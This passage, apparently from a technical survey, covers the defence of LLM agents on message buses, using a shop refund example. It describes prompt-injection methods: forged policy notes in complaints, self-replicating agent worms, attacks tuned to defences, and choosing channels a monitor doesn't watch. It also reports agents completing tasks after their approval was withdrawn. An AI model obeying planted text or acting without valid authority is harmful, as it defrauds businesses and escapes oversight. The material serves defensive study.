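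The figure of 1.5 actions is just the size of the tasks that the researchers delegated. The more important result is that it doesn't grow with the number of systems a company connects. The test used a synthetic environment and no live model, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product. The service also depends on reliable identities, since a stolen token worked when an attacker could present the victim's identity.

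A token does not ensure that an action is right. If the refund agent holds a token for charge 5512, a false complaint about that charge can still lead to a refund. But the token limits the loss to that charge. Without it, the agent could refund any charge in the shop.

Such a token, if placed in a message header, stays in the topic as long as the message does. Everyone with permission to read the topic can copy it, so it must be tied to the receiving agent. A short-lived token may also expire before a consumer that was down all weekend reads the message. The consumer could request a new token when it reads the message, but the service must then check whether the customer still has the authority recorded in the old one.

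### Approvals that lapse before the action

The bus checks permission when a program reads or writes a message, but the action that the message requests may happen much later. Suppose a manager approves a $200 refund at 10:00, and the refund agent publishes the request at 10:02 while the payment service is down for maintenance. At 10:30 the manager discovers that the claim is fraudulent and withdraws the approval. The payment service restarts at 11:00, reads the request and pays the refund. Revoking the refund agent's write permission at 10:30 would not have stopped the payment, because the request was already in the topic.

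Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, studied this problem in agents generally, using 17 security advisories for the agent products Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. All the flaws have since been fixed. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen hadn't shown. In the other five, the approval still applied after something had changed, for instance when somebody rewrote a script that a user had already approved. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in other products.

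He then tested whether agents notice when they lose authority during a task. Five models carried out 18 tasks on local services, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the test software withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for looking up the current status. Each model did 36 such runs under each arrangement. The table shows how often each model completed the task without valid authority.

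| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's systems refused some of its runs as possible cyber misuse. The three strongest models almost always obeyed a notice that reached them in time, so disobedience isn't the main problem. Without a notice, most of them didn't check the status. GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet did so in only 12. A standard benchmark wouldn't have detected this. In three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, four of the models went ahead after a last-second withdrawal in every run, and the official scoring gave them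 full marks because the database ended up in the expected state.

Even a careful agent can't reliably avoid acting on a withdrawn approval by itself, because the approval may be withdrawn just after its last check. Santos-Grueiro therefore has the service that carries out the action check the approval in the same indivisible step. In tests with the coding agent OpenHands, the three strongest models published code to production after a withdrawal in all 12 runs where the service checked only that the code was consistent. When the service also checked the approval, it blocked every publication whose approval had been withdrawn and allowed all 12 legitimate ones. The blocking is expected, since the service enforces the rule the test measures. The agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. In 11 of 12 cases they continued their work by publishing to a staging site for which they had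 a separate approval, as their instructions suggested.

The service also has to find a single approval that meets every condition, instead of checking whether each condition is met by some approval. Suppose a manager approves a refund on version 7 of an order. The order changes to version 8, and the manager approves the refund again, then withdraws the second approval but forgets to withdraw the first. If the service checks separately whether any approval is live and whether any approval is for the current version, both checks pass, although no live approval covers the current version. Santos-Grueiro constructed this case and didn't find it in a real product, but a program that checks a list of conditions could easily make this mistake.

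In the shop, the payment service should look up the approval in the same database transaction that inserts the idempotency key. If another service keeps the approvals, that service issues a single-use reservation for the exact action in Santos-Grueiro's design, and the payment service consumes the reservation when it acts. His version took less than a millisecond longer on average than a simpler authorizer, for a request that took about 50 milliseconds. A reservation remains valid until it expires even if the manager withdraws the approval, so it should last seconds at most. With either method, a withdrawal that arrives while the payment provider is moving the money cannot stop the payment.

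### Brokers that route by content

Some newer designs have no topics for an access control list to refer to. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, RAPS, in which each agent subscribes by declaring its role, such as "Python Expert". Publishers don't name a topic or a recipient. The broker uses either a similarity score or a language model to compare each message's meaning with the declared roles, and delivers the message to the agents that match best.

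This weakens security, because the sender's words now determine who reads the message. In the shop, a complaint worded like a finished ticket summary could reach the refund agent without passing through triage. The influence calculation also stops being useful, since any agent that publishes might reach any other, and an outsider whose text enters anywhere could influence everything.

RAPS adds a further risk because a language model rewrites an agent's role description in light of each new batch of messages, and that description is also the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it works under. The rewriting improves results, and removing it lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 2.6 percentage points. But if the messages contain a stranger's text, the stranger could influence the agent's instructions, which is the goal of prompt injection.

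Li and colleagues include a defence in which each agent runs a monitor, typically a language model, that judges whether messages from other agents are useful and correct. The monitor keeps a reputation for each agent, giving more weight to recent behaviour, and the broker steers messages away from agents with bad reputations. Li and colleagues tested the defence on MMLU by replacing some of the five agents with ones instructed to mislead the others. With three misleading agents, accuracy fell from 88.2% to 83.0%. Without the reputation system, it fell from 86.9% to 33.3%, and most competing designs did worse still.

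That is a strong result against consistently bad agents, but the shop's triage agent is honest nearly all the time and would have an excellent reputation when it passed on a planted sentence. The test also measured correct answers to exam questions, but an accurate message can still go to an agent that shouldn't see it or act on it.

An operator can combine content-based routing with ordinary permissions. Code would first look up which agents may receive messages from a given source, using a fixed list that the agents can't edit, and the broker would match content only among those agents. Complaints from the public form could then go to whichever of several triage agents suited them best, but never directly to the refund agent.

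## Limiting what an agent may do after reading a message

Routing and topic permissions determine which agent receives a complaint and where that agent can write. Within those limits, a complaint that fools the triage agent can still steer everything the agent does. The safest approach is to assume that some messages will fool the model and to decide in advance what a fooled agent can do.

### Attackers who adapt

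Many defences against injection look strong because their designers tested them on a fixed list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 people. They got past 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences emphasize the trusted instructions, one by marking them and one by repeating them. As few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks worked against these two, compared with more than 95% of the tuned attacks.

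Both models and attackers have improved since then. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., November 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test in which 16 cooperating agents searched for text that would make a model call an unrelated tool. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the most robust target, also Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 150 tries in 87 of 100 scenarios and 320 tries in 66. Kimi K3 and two other open-weight models each resisted in one scenario. Weaker attackers had almost no success against Gemini 4 Argon in 150 tries, so a model that looks safe today may prove vulnerable once better attackers exist.

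Google ran its models without their extra safeguards, so the results look worse than a real product's might. However, the tool calls the attackers wanted were harmless and, like a refund, didn't look dangerous, so a model couldn't refuse them on that basis.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Repetition therefore helps the attacker less than it would if attempts were independent, but still enough that a public form needs some protection outside the model.

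### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until models can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three abilities within a session: processing untrustworthy input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

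Removing an ability is more reliable than telling the agent not to use it. In Shah's LogJack trials, Llama ran the planted command 30% of the time even when told only to report. It couldn't have done so without a tool for running commands.

On an event bus, several agents can each obey the rule while together they break it.

| Agent | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Acts outside the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
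| Triage agent | Yes, customer-messages | No | No |
| Refund agent | Apparently not, since it reads only the shop's own topics | Yes, orders | Yes, through the payment service |

The triage agent turns the customer's text into a summary that the refund agent reads, so the shop as a whole has all three abilities, even though each agent seems to have at most two. Meta's rule counts abilities within a session, and no single session covers both agents. An operator can correct for this by using the calculation from the access control list to find every topic that an outsider can influence, and treating those topics as untrusted input. The refund agent then counts as having all three abilities and needs either supervision or a redesign.

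The rule is also too permissive in places. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces a diagram that labels every pair of abilities "safe". But an agent that reads complaints and can email anyone from the shop's address could send customers a fraudulent link, even without access to private data. The rule also treats a customer who can only choose between two buttons the same as one who can write a page of text. Labels on the data allow finer distinctions.

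### Labels that follow the data

An information-flow label is a tag stating how far data can be trusted and who may see it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts labels with access control, which only decides whether an agent may open a resource. Labels also govern how the data is used afterwards because they carry over to derived data, as Louck's memory labels do. *SPA* (2026), a design for long-running agents, gives the two classic rules, that secret data shouldn't reach anyone without permission to see it and that untrustworthy data shouldn't influence an action that requires trustworthy input.

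Suppose a label consists of a set of permitted readers R and a trust level t, with 0 for untrusted and 1 for trusted. *APPA* (2026) combines two labels like this:

(R₁, t₁) combined with (R₂, t₂) gives (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

Only readers allowed to see both inputs may read the result, which takes the lower of the two trust levels. In the shop, support staff, finance staff and customer 42 may read the complaint, which is untrusted. Finance staff, warehouse staff and customer 42 may read the order record, which is trusted. If an agent uses both to write a refund proposal, only finance staff and customer 42 may read it, and the proposal is untrusted. Support staff may not read the proposal because it might reveal something from the order record.

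It's hard to tell which parts of a model's input influenced its output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the output the combined label of everything in the input. This is safe but strict. If an agent reads 50 complaints in one batch, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted, and only people permitted to read all 50 may see it. An agent that runs for months without clearing its context will eventually be unable to do much. The shop should start each complaint with an empty context and attach labels to anything it stores.

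A program outside the model checks the labels when the agent tries to act. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft give two basic policies. A consequential tool call may go ahead only if its label is trusted, and data may leave only through a channel whose readers all have permission to see it. On a bus, those readers are everyone with read permission on the topic, so the program would stop the agent from publishing the refund proposal to a topic that warehouse staff can read.

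All of this depends on the first label being right, so the shop shouldn't let producers choose it. A program at the entrance to the bus can assign labels using a fixed list of topics and fields. In the orders topic, it would mark the amount as trusted and the delivery note, which the customer typed, as untrusted. It should also treat unlabelled data as untrusted. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed version of Costa and colleagues' system trusts such data.

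### A refund, field by field

The trust policy, if applied strictly, would block every refund because each one begins with a customer's words, so the shop has to decide exactly what those words may influence. Suppose customer 42, who is logged in, complains about an order. Ordinary code finds the customer's four recent orders, a model with no tools reads the complaint and picks one of them or "none", and code fills in the other refund details.

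| Field of the refund request | Where the value comes from | What the complaint can change |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The login | Nothing |
| Order | A list of the account's own orders | Which one the model picks, if any |
| Amount | The orders topic | Nothing, once the model has picked an order |
| Payee | The card that paid for the order, from the orders topic | Nothing, once the model has picked an order |
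| Reason | A fixed list | Which reason the model picks |

Suppose the complaint contains a planted instruction to refund $900 to a different card, and it completely fools the model. The model can still only pick one of customer 42's four orders, and its output has no field for a card number or an amount. At worst, customer 42 gets a refund on the wrong one of their own orders.

The complaint's influence can be measured in bits. A choice among five options carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, and a choice of reason adds a little more, while free text has no such limit. Costa and colleagues let a policy accept untrusted data when its type limits it to very few bits, such as a yes or no. So few bits make it very hard to pass on an instruction, but they don't limit the loss from a wrong answer, since a single yes or no can approve a refund for a $900 laptop.

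The design doesn't stop customer 42 from lying. A false claim that the parcel never arrived can still lead to a wrongful refund, because the complaint contains no planted instruction, the order belongs to the customer, and the amount, payee and labels are all correct.

Payment records can settle a claim about a double charge, but they can't show whether a parcel arrived. The closest record is the carrier's delivery scan, and the shop could refund automatically when there isn't one. When a scan exists and the customer denies receiving anything, the claim may be false, or a thief may have taken the parcel, or the driver may have left it at the wrong house. The shop could send such cases to a person, or accept small claims up to a yearly limit per customer. Shops with human staff face the same problem, and the labels at least limit what a customer can gain from each false claim to the price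 of their own order.

### Splitting reading from acting

The refund design separates the model that reads the complaint from the program that acts. The programmer Simon Willison described the general idea in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern. One model plans and has the tools but never reads untrusted content, which goes to a second, quarantined model that has no tools and only answers questions about the content.

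The quarantined model's answers need to be narrow, because a free-form answer could carry a planted sentence. *L3M* (2026) gives an example in which an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write. A temporary helper with no network access and no project files reads each report and returns one of three words, so each answer carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. A planted instruction can take over the helper, but it can only change which word the helper returns, as long as timing and errors reveal nothing more. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) allows five types of answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal number, a date, or a choice from a list. Numbers should have limits too, because "quantity: 9,000" can do damage without containing an instruction.

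This pattern suits an event bus. The quarantined model's answers can go to their own topic, say complaint-fields, whose schema has no free-text field that could carry a planted sentence. A fixed program can then read complaint-fields and publish the refund request, so ordinary refunds no longer need a refund agent. If the shop keeps a refund agent for harder cases, it must deny the agent access to customer-messages. *L3M* notes that an agent that also fetches the original page reads the planted instruction anyway.

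The drawback is that some complaints don't fit the list. For example, a complaint that a birthday parcel arrived wet and a day late may not match any of the reasons. The model can answer "other" and leave the complaint to a person, but a shop with many unusual complaints would save little work. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes the same trade-off. Passing on a restricted version of the content, instead of hiding it completely, lets the acting agent adapt to what it contains, but the compression loses part of the context.

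*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) proposes a looser arrangement in which a helper keeps its tools, but the labels restrict how it can use them after it reads something untrusted. For example, the triage agent could look up the customer's account and then read the complaint. After that, it could only write to ticket-summaries.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a machine-checked analysis, finds that an attacker who can see the calls the security program refused, including their arguments, can learn about private data that influenced the quarantined model's answer. Showing only the name of the refused tool reveals nothing. Many operators would naturally publish refused calls to a log topic, and they should leave out the arguments if many people can read that topic.

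### What separation costs

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, is the best-known implementation of the dual LLM pattern. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short Python program that specifies the tool calls to make. The program calls the quarantined model when it needs to interpret untrusted content. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call. Content the program reads can affect which branch runs but can't add new steps.

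AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, with attacks planted in the data that the agent's tools return. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the attacks it was meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

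FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, lets an agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides it behind a variable name, so the planning model can pass the data along without reading it. The model can also ask an isolated model about the variable, or read the data itself, which restricts what the agent may do next. In tests with GPT-4o in 2025, 152 injections succeeded against an agent with no defence. None succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks on, or against an ordinary agent with the same kind of labels and checks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed without an attack.

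| AgentDojo setting | No defence | Ordinary agent with labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed about half of all tasks, averaged over the four settings, so its protection greatly reduced how many tasks the agent could finish. The loss was smaller with a better model, OpenAI's o1, which raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

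An agent on a bus usually can't know what to do until it has read the message. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that existing benchmarks neglect such tasks, which makes defences that ignore what the agent reads look better than they are. They tested eight defences on a benchmark that includes these tasks, and none was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. The shop may lose less by limiting its agent than the benchmarks suggest. A personal assistant needs a new plan for every request, but the shop handles the same few kinds of complaint all day, so a programmer can write and test the plan once.

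The agents in these tests worked alone. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent fetched the records, and the second included a summary of them in its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

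Multi-CaMeL splits each request into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instruction, which can't contain anything derived from a tool's output, and the data travels separately with its labels. In tests on an extended AgentDojo, the average attack success rate over five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Two older models account for most of the 12.9%, and no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average.

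Peters-Gill and colleagues tested agents that call each other directly and left message queues as an open problem. The principle carries over fairly easily to the shop. A message from one agent to another could have an instruction field that code fills from a fixed list, and data fields that the receiving planner never reads. Proving that the whole system is safe would be harder, because agents on a bus can write to each other in loops and no single user starts the work.

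None of these figures comes from attackers who adapted to the defence. Narisetty and colleagues point out that this was also true of the earlier defences before Nasr and colleagues broke them. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for ordinary attacks, but the test used only one small model and one attack template. *AutoDojo* (2026), which adapts its attacks automatically, tested ten defences. A filter that had stopped every fixed attack let 28% of the adapted ones through, while some defences outside the model still gave protection. This is to be expected, since an attacker who persuades a model to propose a payment can't persuade a fixed rule to allow it, though the attacker can still look for a mistake in the rule.

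### Checking each tool call

An operator who doesn't want to rebuild an agent can put a program between the agent and its tools. The reason to do so, according to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), is that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is allowed to take there.

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a program that approves or refuses each call an agent makes to an MCP tool. The agent states a purpose from a fixed list. The program then checks, among other things, whether the policy allows that purpose, whether the agent has completed the required earlier steps, and whether sensitive values came from a trusted source. If every check passes, the program issues a signed token for that action. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money works once and expires after 30 seconds, and the agent must have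 checked the balance first. The program refuses the transfer if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text.

On AgentDojo, AgentCap cut successful attacks from 45.6% to 5.1% on GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero on GPT-5.4. Without attacks, GPT-4o completed 3.1 percentage points fewer tasks with AgentCap, and GPT-5.4 completed 7.2 points fewer. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, successful attacks fell from 23.2% to 8.6% for GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero for GPT-5.4, while task completion fell by 11.7 and 5.9 points. Each figure comes from a single run. Suresh and Gao also wrote the rules after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, whereas a shop must write its rules before it sees next month's complaints. Some of the remaining attacks only aimed to change the agent's answer, so no tool call revealed them. The others used a value that the policy didn't protect or an unlabelled field.

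For the shop, checking that a payee came from a trusted source isn't enough. An accomplice who once bought something has a card in the orders topic, so that card would pass the check. The rule has to require the payee to be the card that paid for this particular order.

AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and drops by 30% with each refused or abnormal action. Three such actions in a row reduce it to 0.27, and below 0.3 AgentCap revokes all the agent's permissions. This works well against a misbehaving agent, but an outsider who can provoke three refusals with three strange complaints could shut down the triage agent for everybody. On a bus, it would be better to also keep a score for each customer account and block the account first.

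*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) presents Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, a program that controls both an agent's tool calls and what the tools return. The data owner sets limits on what any agent may do, and an agent's developer can only tighten them. Before a call runs, the program can refuse it, hold it for a decision, or narrow the query. After the call, and before the model reads the result, it removes records and fields the agent shouldn't see.

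The test ran four models on 71 tasks using imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two work-tracking products. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, a protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. Agents that had only written rules for handling data failed in 57.6% of trials, compared with 0.2% for agents that also had the program. The written rules led agents to disclose less in their answers but barely changed what they read or did. Having a second model review the answers didn't help much either, because the review came after the tools had run. With that review, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 still failed in 58.6% of trials.

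The share of tasks completed, as judged by a model, fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of the drop was intended, because 12 of the 71 tasks included a request that the policy was meant to refuse or hold. Only five tasks needed no intervention, so the test can't show how often the program would interfere with ordinary work. Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda, which sells a streaming platform, but they didn't run the test on an event bus.

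### People who approve

When no record can settle a claim, a person may have to decide. But few shops could afford to have someone approve every action. If 2,000 complaints arrived each day and each took three minutes to review, the reviews would take 100 hours a day. That would require more than 12 full-time reviewers, so the agent would save the shop very little.

Human approval is most useful for actions that are expensive, hard to undo, or based on a claim that no trusted record supports. The shop can pay a refund automatically when the payment records show two charges. It can ask a person to approve refunds above $200, refunds for deliveries the customer denies receiving, and any request to pay a card other than the original one. Labels help because they mark which values came from untrusted text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites work that combines labels with approval to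 reduce the number of approval requests without making agents less useful.

A smaller number of requests still forms a queue. If one reviewer handles 20 requests an hour, then in the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and varying review times, the average time from arrival to decision is 1 / (20 − λ) hours, where λ is the number of requests arriving per hour.

| Requests per hour | Average time to a decision |
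|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes |
| 18 | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 1 hour |
| 20 or more | Grows without limit |

An attacker who adds nine requests an hour to the usual ten can therefore make everyone wait ten times as long. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, a held call expires as a refusal if nobody decides in time. Refusing the payment is right, but the complaint should go back in the queue. Otherwise, a flood of false complaints would cancel honest customers' refunds. A limit on open requests per account makes flooding harder. Rereading old messages can also fill the queue, unless the program merges requests with the same idempotency key.

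Long queues make reviewers careless too. Costa and colleagues mention confirmation fatigue, and Millstone and colleagues warn that reviewers can start approving requests without checking them. They suggest revising the policy when the number of requests rises, but they didn't measure how well people review. The shop could measure this by occasionally inserting a false request that a careful reviewer should reject.

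The content of an approval request matters as much as the number of requests. The screen should show the exact amount, the card, the order and the source of each value, not just "Approve refund for customer 42?" It should put the customer's own words, clearly labeled, beside the agent's summary, since Pasquini and colleagues found that agents can make a false story more convincing by adding correct details. It should also show evidence missing from the summary, such as "the carrier recorded a delivery on 3 May". Code has to assemble this screen, because a fooled agent would leave out evidence against its request.

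The approval should cover only what the reviewer saw. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) ties each approval to the exact bytes that will run and lets the agent use it only once. It also warns that the separation between proposing and approving fails when agents can send approvals through one another. This could happen in the shop if the refund agent had write access to the topic where reviewers publish their decisions, or if an overworked reviewer let an assistant click "approve".

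## When one agent's output is another agent's input

A reviewer who approves a refund looks at one complaint, but by then agents may have repeated its contents in several other messages. Suppose the shop connects two more agents to ticket-summaries. A reply agent drafts answers to customers, and a report agent writes a summary of common problems to a new topic, daily-digest. The refund agent also reads the digest to learn about current faults. The outsider then submits the complaint with the forged note from the billing department, and the triage agent writes that billing has verified the double charge.

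### How one complaint multiplies

If the triage agent called the refund agent directly, only the refund agent would receive the false summary. On the bus, three agents read it, because reading a message doesn't remove it. Any agent the shop adds before the retention period ends can read it too.

Each agent then restates the claim under its own name. The report agent writes in its digest that billing has confirmed double charges this week, and the broker attributes that message to the report agent. If the refund agent checks the summary against the digest, it finds what looks like a second source, although both messages come from the same web form. Louck's rule of counting dependent sources as one would prevent this mistake, but only if the digest has a provenance record that leads back to the form.

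Agents can also trigger each other in a loop. Suppose the refund agent may publish questions about unclear summaries to a topic called ticket-questions, and the triage agent answers each one with a new summary. A complaint worded so that every answer raises another question could keep both agents busy for a long time without either breaking a permission rule. If each question leads on average to r further questions, the expected total is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1 / (1 − r) when r is below 1. That is two questions if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit.

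A loop can also run slowly. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes agents that keep notes on pending work, which their software shows to the model on a schedule. If an agent copies planted text into its notes, a later scheduled run can post the text to a shared channel, where other agents copy it into their own notes, without the attacker doing anything after the first message.

### Measured spread between agents

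Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together*, surveyed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. They warn that a failure in one of these systems doesn't prove that the agents' interaction caused it. Of 21 evaluations that could have compared the group with a single agent, only six did. The success rates below also measure different things, so they don't show which system is safest.

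*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) is an early demonstration of planted text that copies itself from agent to agent. A document reader passed its output down a line of agents with roles such as summarizer and editor. The planted text instructed each agent to repeat the whole text in its output and do what the attacker wanted. The attack worked best when every agent could see the full message history. When agents saw only part of it, the success rate was about 20% lower, because a single agent that failed to repeat the text stopped the spread. With partial history, text without the copying instruction seldom got past two agents. The shop limits history in a similar way as long as the refund agent can't read customer-messages.

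In another test, Lee and Tiwari had 10 to 50 agents hold conversations in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The planted text reached all 10 agents in 4.7 rounds on average, and all 50 in about 11. It spread this far only because it manipulated the agents' memory. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen partly by a model's importance scores, and the text got the model to give it the top score. Without the high score, the infection died out after three rounds. Planted text in a topic doesn't have to compete to be recalled, because a consumer normally reads every message in order.

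False claims can spread between agents without any instruction to copy them. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, gave the first agent in each of six popular frameworks an outdated notice about a data source. In five of the six, every agent eventually relied on the notice, even in systems where some agents were assigned to review the others' work. In the two frameworks where a supervisor coordinates several workers, an error that started with the supervisor reached every agent, but the infection rate was only 9.7% and 15.9% when it started with a worker.

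Xie and colleagues also tested an attacker who can only insert a message. A bare false claim usually failed, but wording it as company policy or an administrator's decision raised the success rate to between 85% and 100% in five of the frameworks. The forged billing note in the shop's complaint uses the same technique.

In their mathematical model, each message that repeats a claim gives an agent another chance to believe it, much as each new complaint gives an attacker another try. If each message has a 20% chance of convincing the agent, five independent messages have a 67% chance. Real repetitions are not independent, but the refund agent is probably still more likely to believe a claim that appears in both a summary and the digest than one that appears in only one of them.

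In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an open-source platform whose agents share chat channels with people and other agents. A single message can make an agent write the attacker's text into a configuration file that it loads at every start, and the agent then passes the text on to others in the channel. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models. It spread through chains of up to five agents, and weakened mainly because the models reworded the text. Rewording would do less to stop a short false claim such as "verified by billing". The platform's sandbox, which isolates an agent's tools from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely, but hardly any of the public configurations the researchers examined used such controls.

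Other results are more reassuring. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues told one of six agents on a shared coding project to spread an idea, such as whale conservation or the supremacy of AI over humans. The call for AI supremacy spread among agents using DeepSeek V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those using GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A short warning in the agents' instructions gave almost complete protection, and the researchers judge the risk to be real but currently limited. In a single case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent refused more than 14 variations of a request to broadcast planted instructions to other agents. These attempts were fairly conspicuous, though, and an agent can more easily notice a strange ideology than a false statement that billing has checked a charge.

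Message signing may not help as much as one experiment suggests. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested six agents running on models from 2024 and found that signatures with provenance records cut successful injections between agents from 31% to 2.8%. They explain that planted instructions can't forge a signature. But in the tests by Chen and colleagues, output that planted text had already corrupted received a valid signature, so no forgery was needed.

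None of these papers reports using Kafka or an MQTT broker. Lee and Tiwari's agents talked to each other directly, Xie and colleagues' agents exchanged messages inside agent frameworks, and Papadopoulos and colleagues' agents used private messages and shared files. OpenClaw's chat channels come closest to a topic, because one post can reach every agent in the channel. Zhan and colleagues used an MQTT broker in their home-automation tests, but they measured whether it accepted forged commands, not how text spread from one agent to the next.

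### Which topics to watch most closely

Having a model inspect every message on a large bus would be slow and expensive. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) ranks the channels between agents by how much harm a false message there would do. The influence calculation from the access control list shows which topics an outsider can affect, and a ranking like this helps an operator decide which of those topics to protect first.

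MESA ranks the channels between agents on eight measures and averages the ranks. Six of the measures come from the map of which agent sends messages to which. For example, a channel ranks higher if many of the shortest routes between agents pass through it, or if no other route exists. The other two are how much accuracy on ordinary tasks falls when the channel is cut, and how much it falls when the channel's messages are replaced with uninformative filler. MESA therefore needs no data from past attacks.

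The main test resembled the shop. Five agents decided on refunds, exchanges and repairs, and each saw only the records that its role required. The researchers replaced the messages on one channel at a time with false but relevant information. The most damaging fifth of the channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks. MESA's top 10%, only one or two channels in systems this small, covered 33.9%, compared with 15.5% for a random choice and 39.6% for a ranking based on the actual attack results.

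Li and colleagues then added a detector that checks whether a message agrees with the receiving agent's other evidence.

| Channels with the detector | Attacks prevented | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| MESA's top 20% | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Monitoring the fifth of channels that MESA ranked highest was almost as effective as monitoring all of them, and it caused fewer false alarms. But the detector missed about two-thirds of the attacks even when it covered every channel, so a better ranking can't improve the result much.

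The ranking also helps an attacker who obtains it. In a separate test with two protected channels, attackers who knew which two were protected succeeded 58.3% of the time, compared with 9.2% for attackers who knew only the ranking. Choosing the two protected channels at random from the top four before each run changed these rates to 47.8% and 12.8%.

MESA worked inside an agent framework rather than on a broker, and it helps less when several agents hold the same information. But it also found that agents believed false database reports more readily than false text from the agent that talked to customers, which applies directly to the shop. The refund agent treats the orders topic as fact, so the shop should protect that topic especially well.

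### Testing writes on a private copy

A program can also test what an agent's messages would do before other consumers see them. In AgileLog, the log design by Bhat and colleagues, an agent writes to a fork, a private version of the log. Their implementation, Bolt, creates a fork in about 50 microseconds regardless of the log's length, because the fork points to the stored messages instead of duplicating them. The fork keeps receiving new messages from the main log and holds them alongside the agent's messages in order of arrival, but the agent's messages don't appear on the main log. A program then checks the result and either promotes the fork, which makes it the main log, or deletes it.

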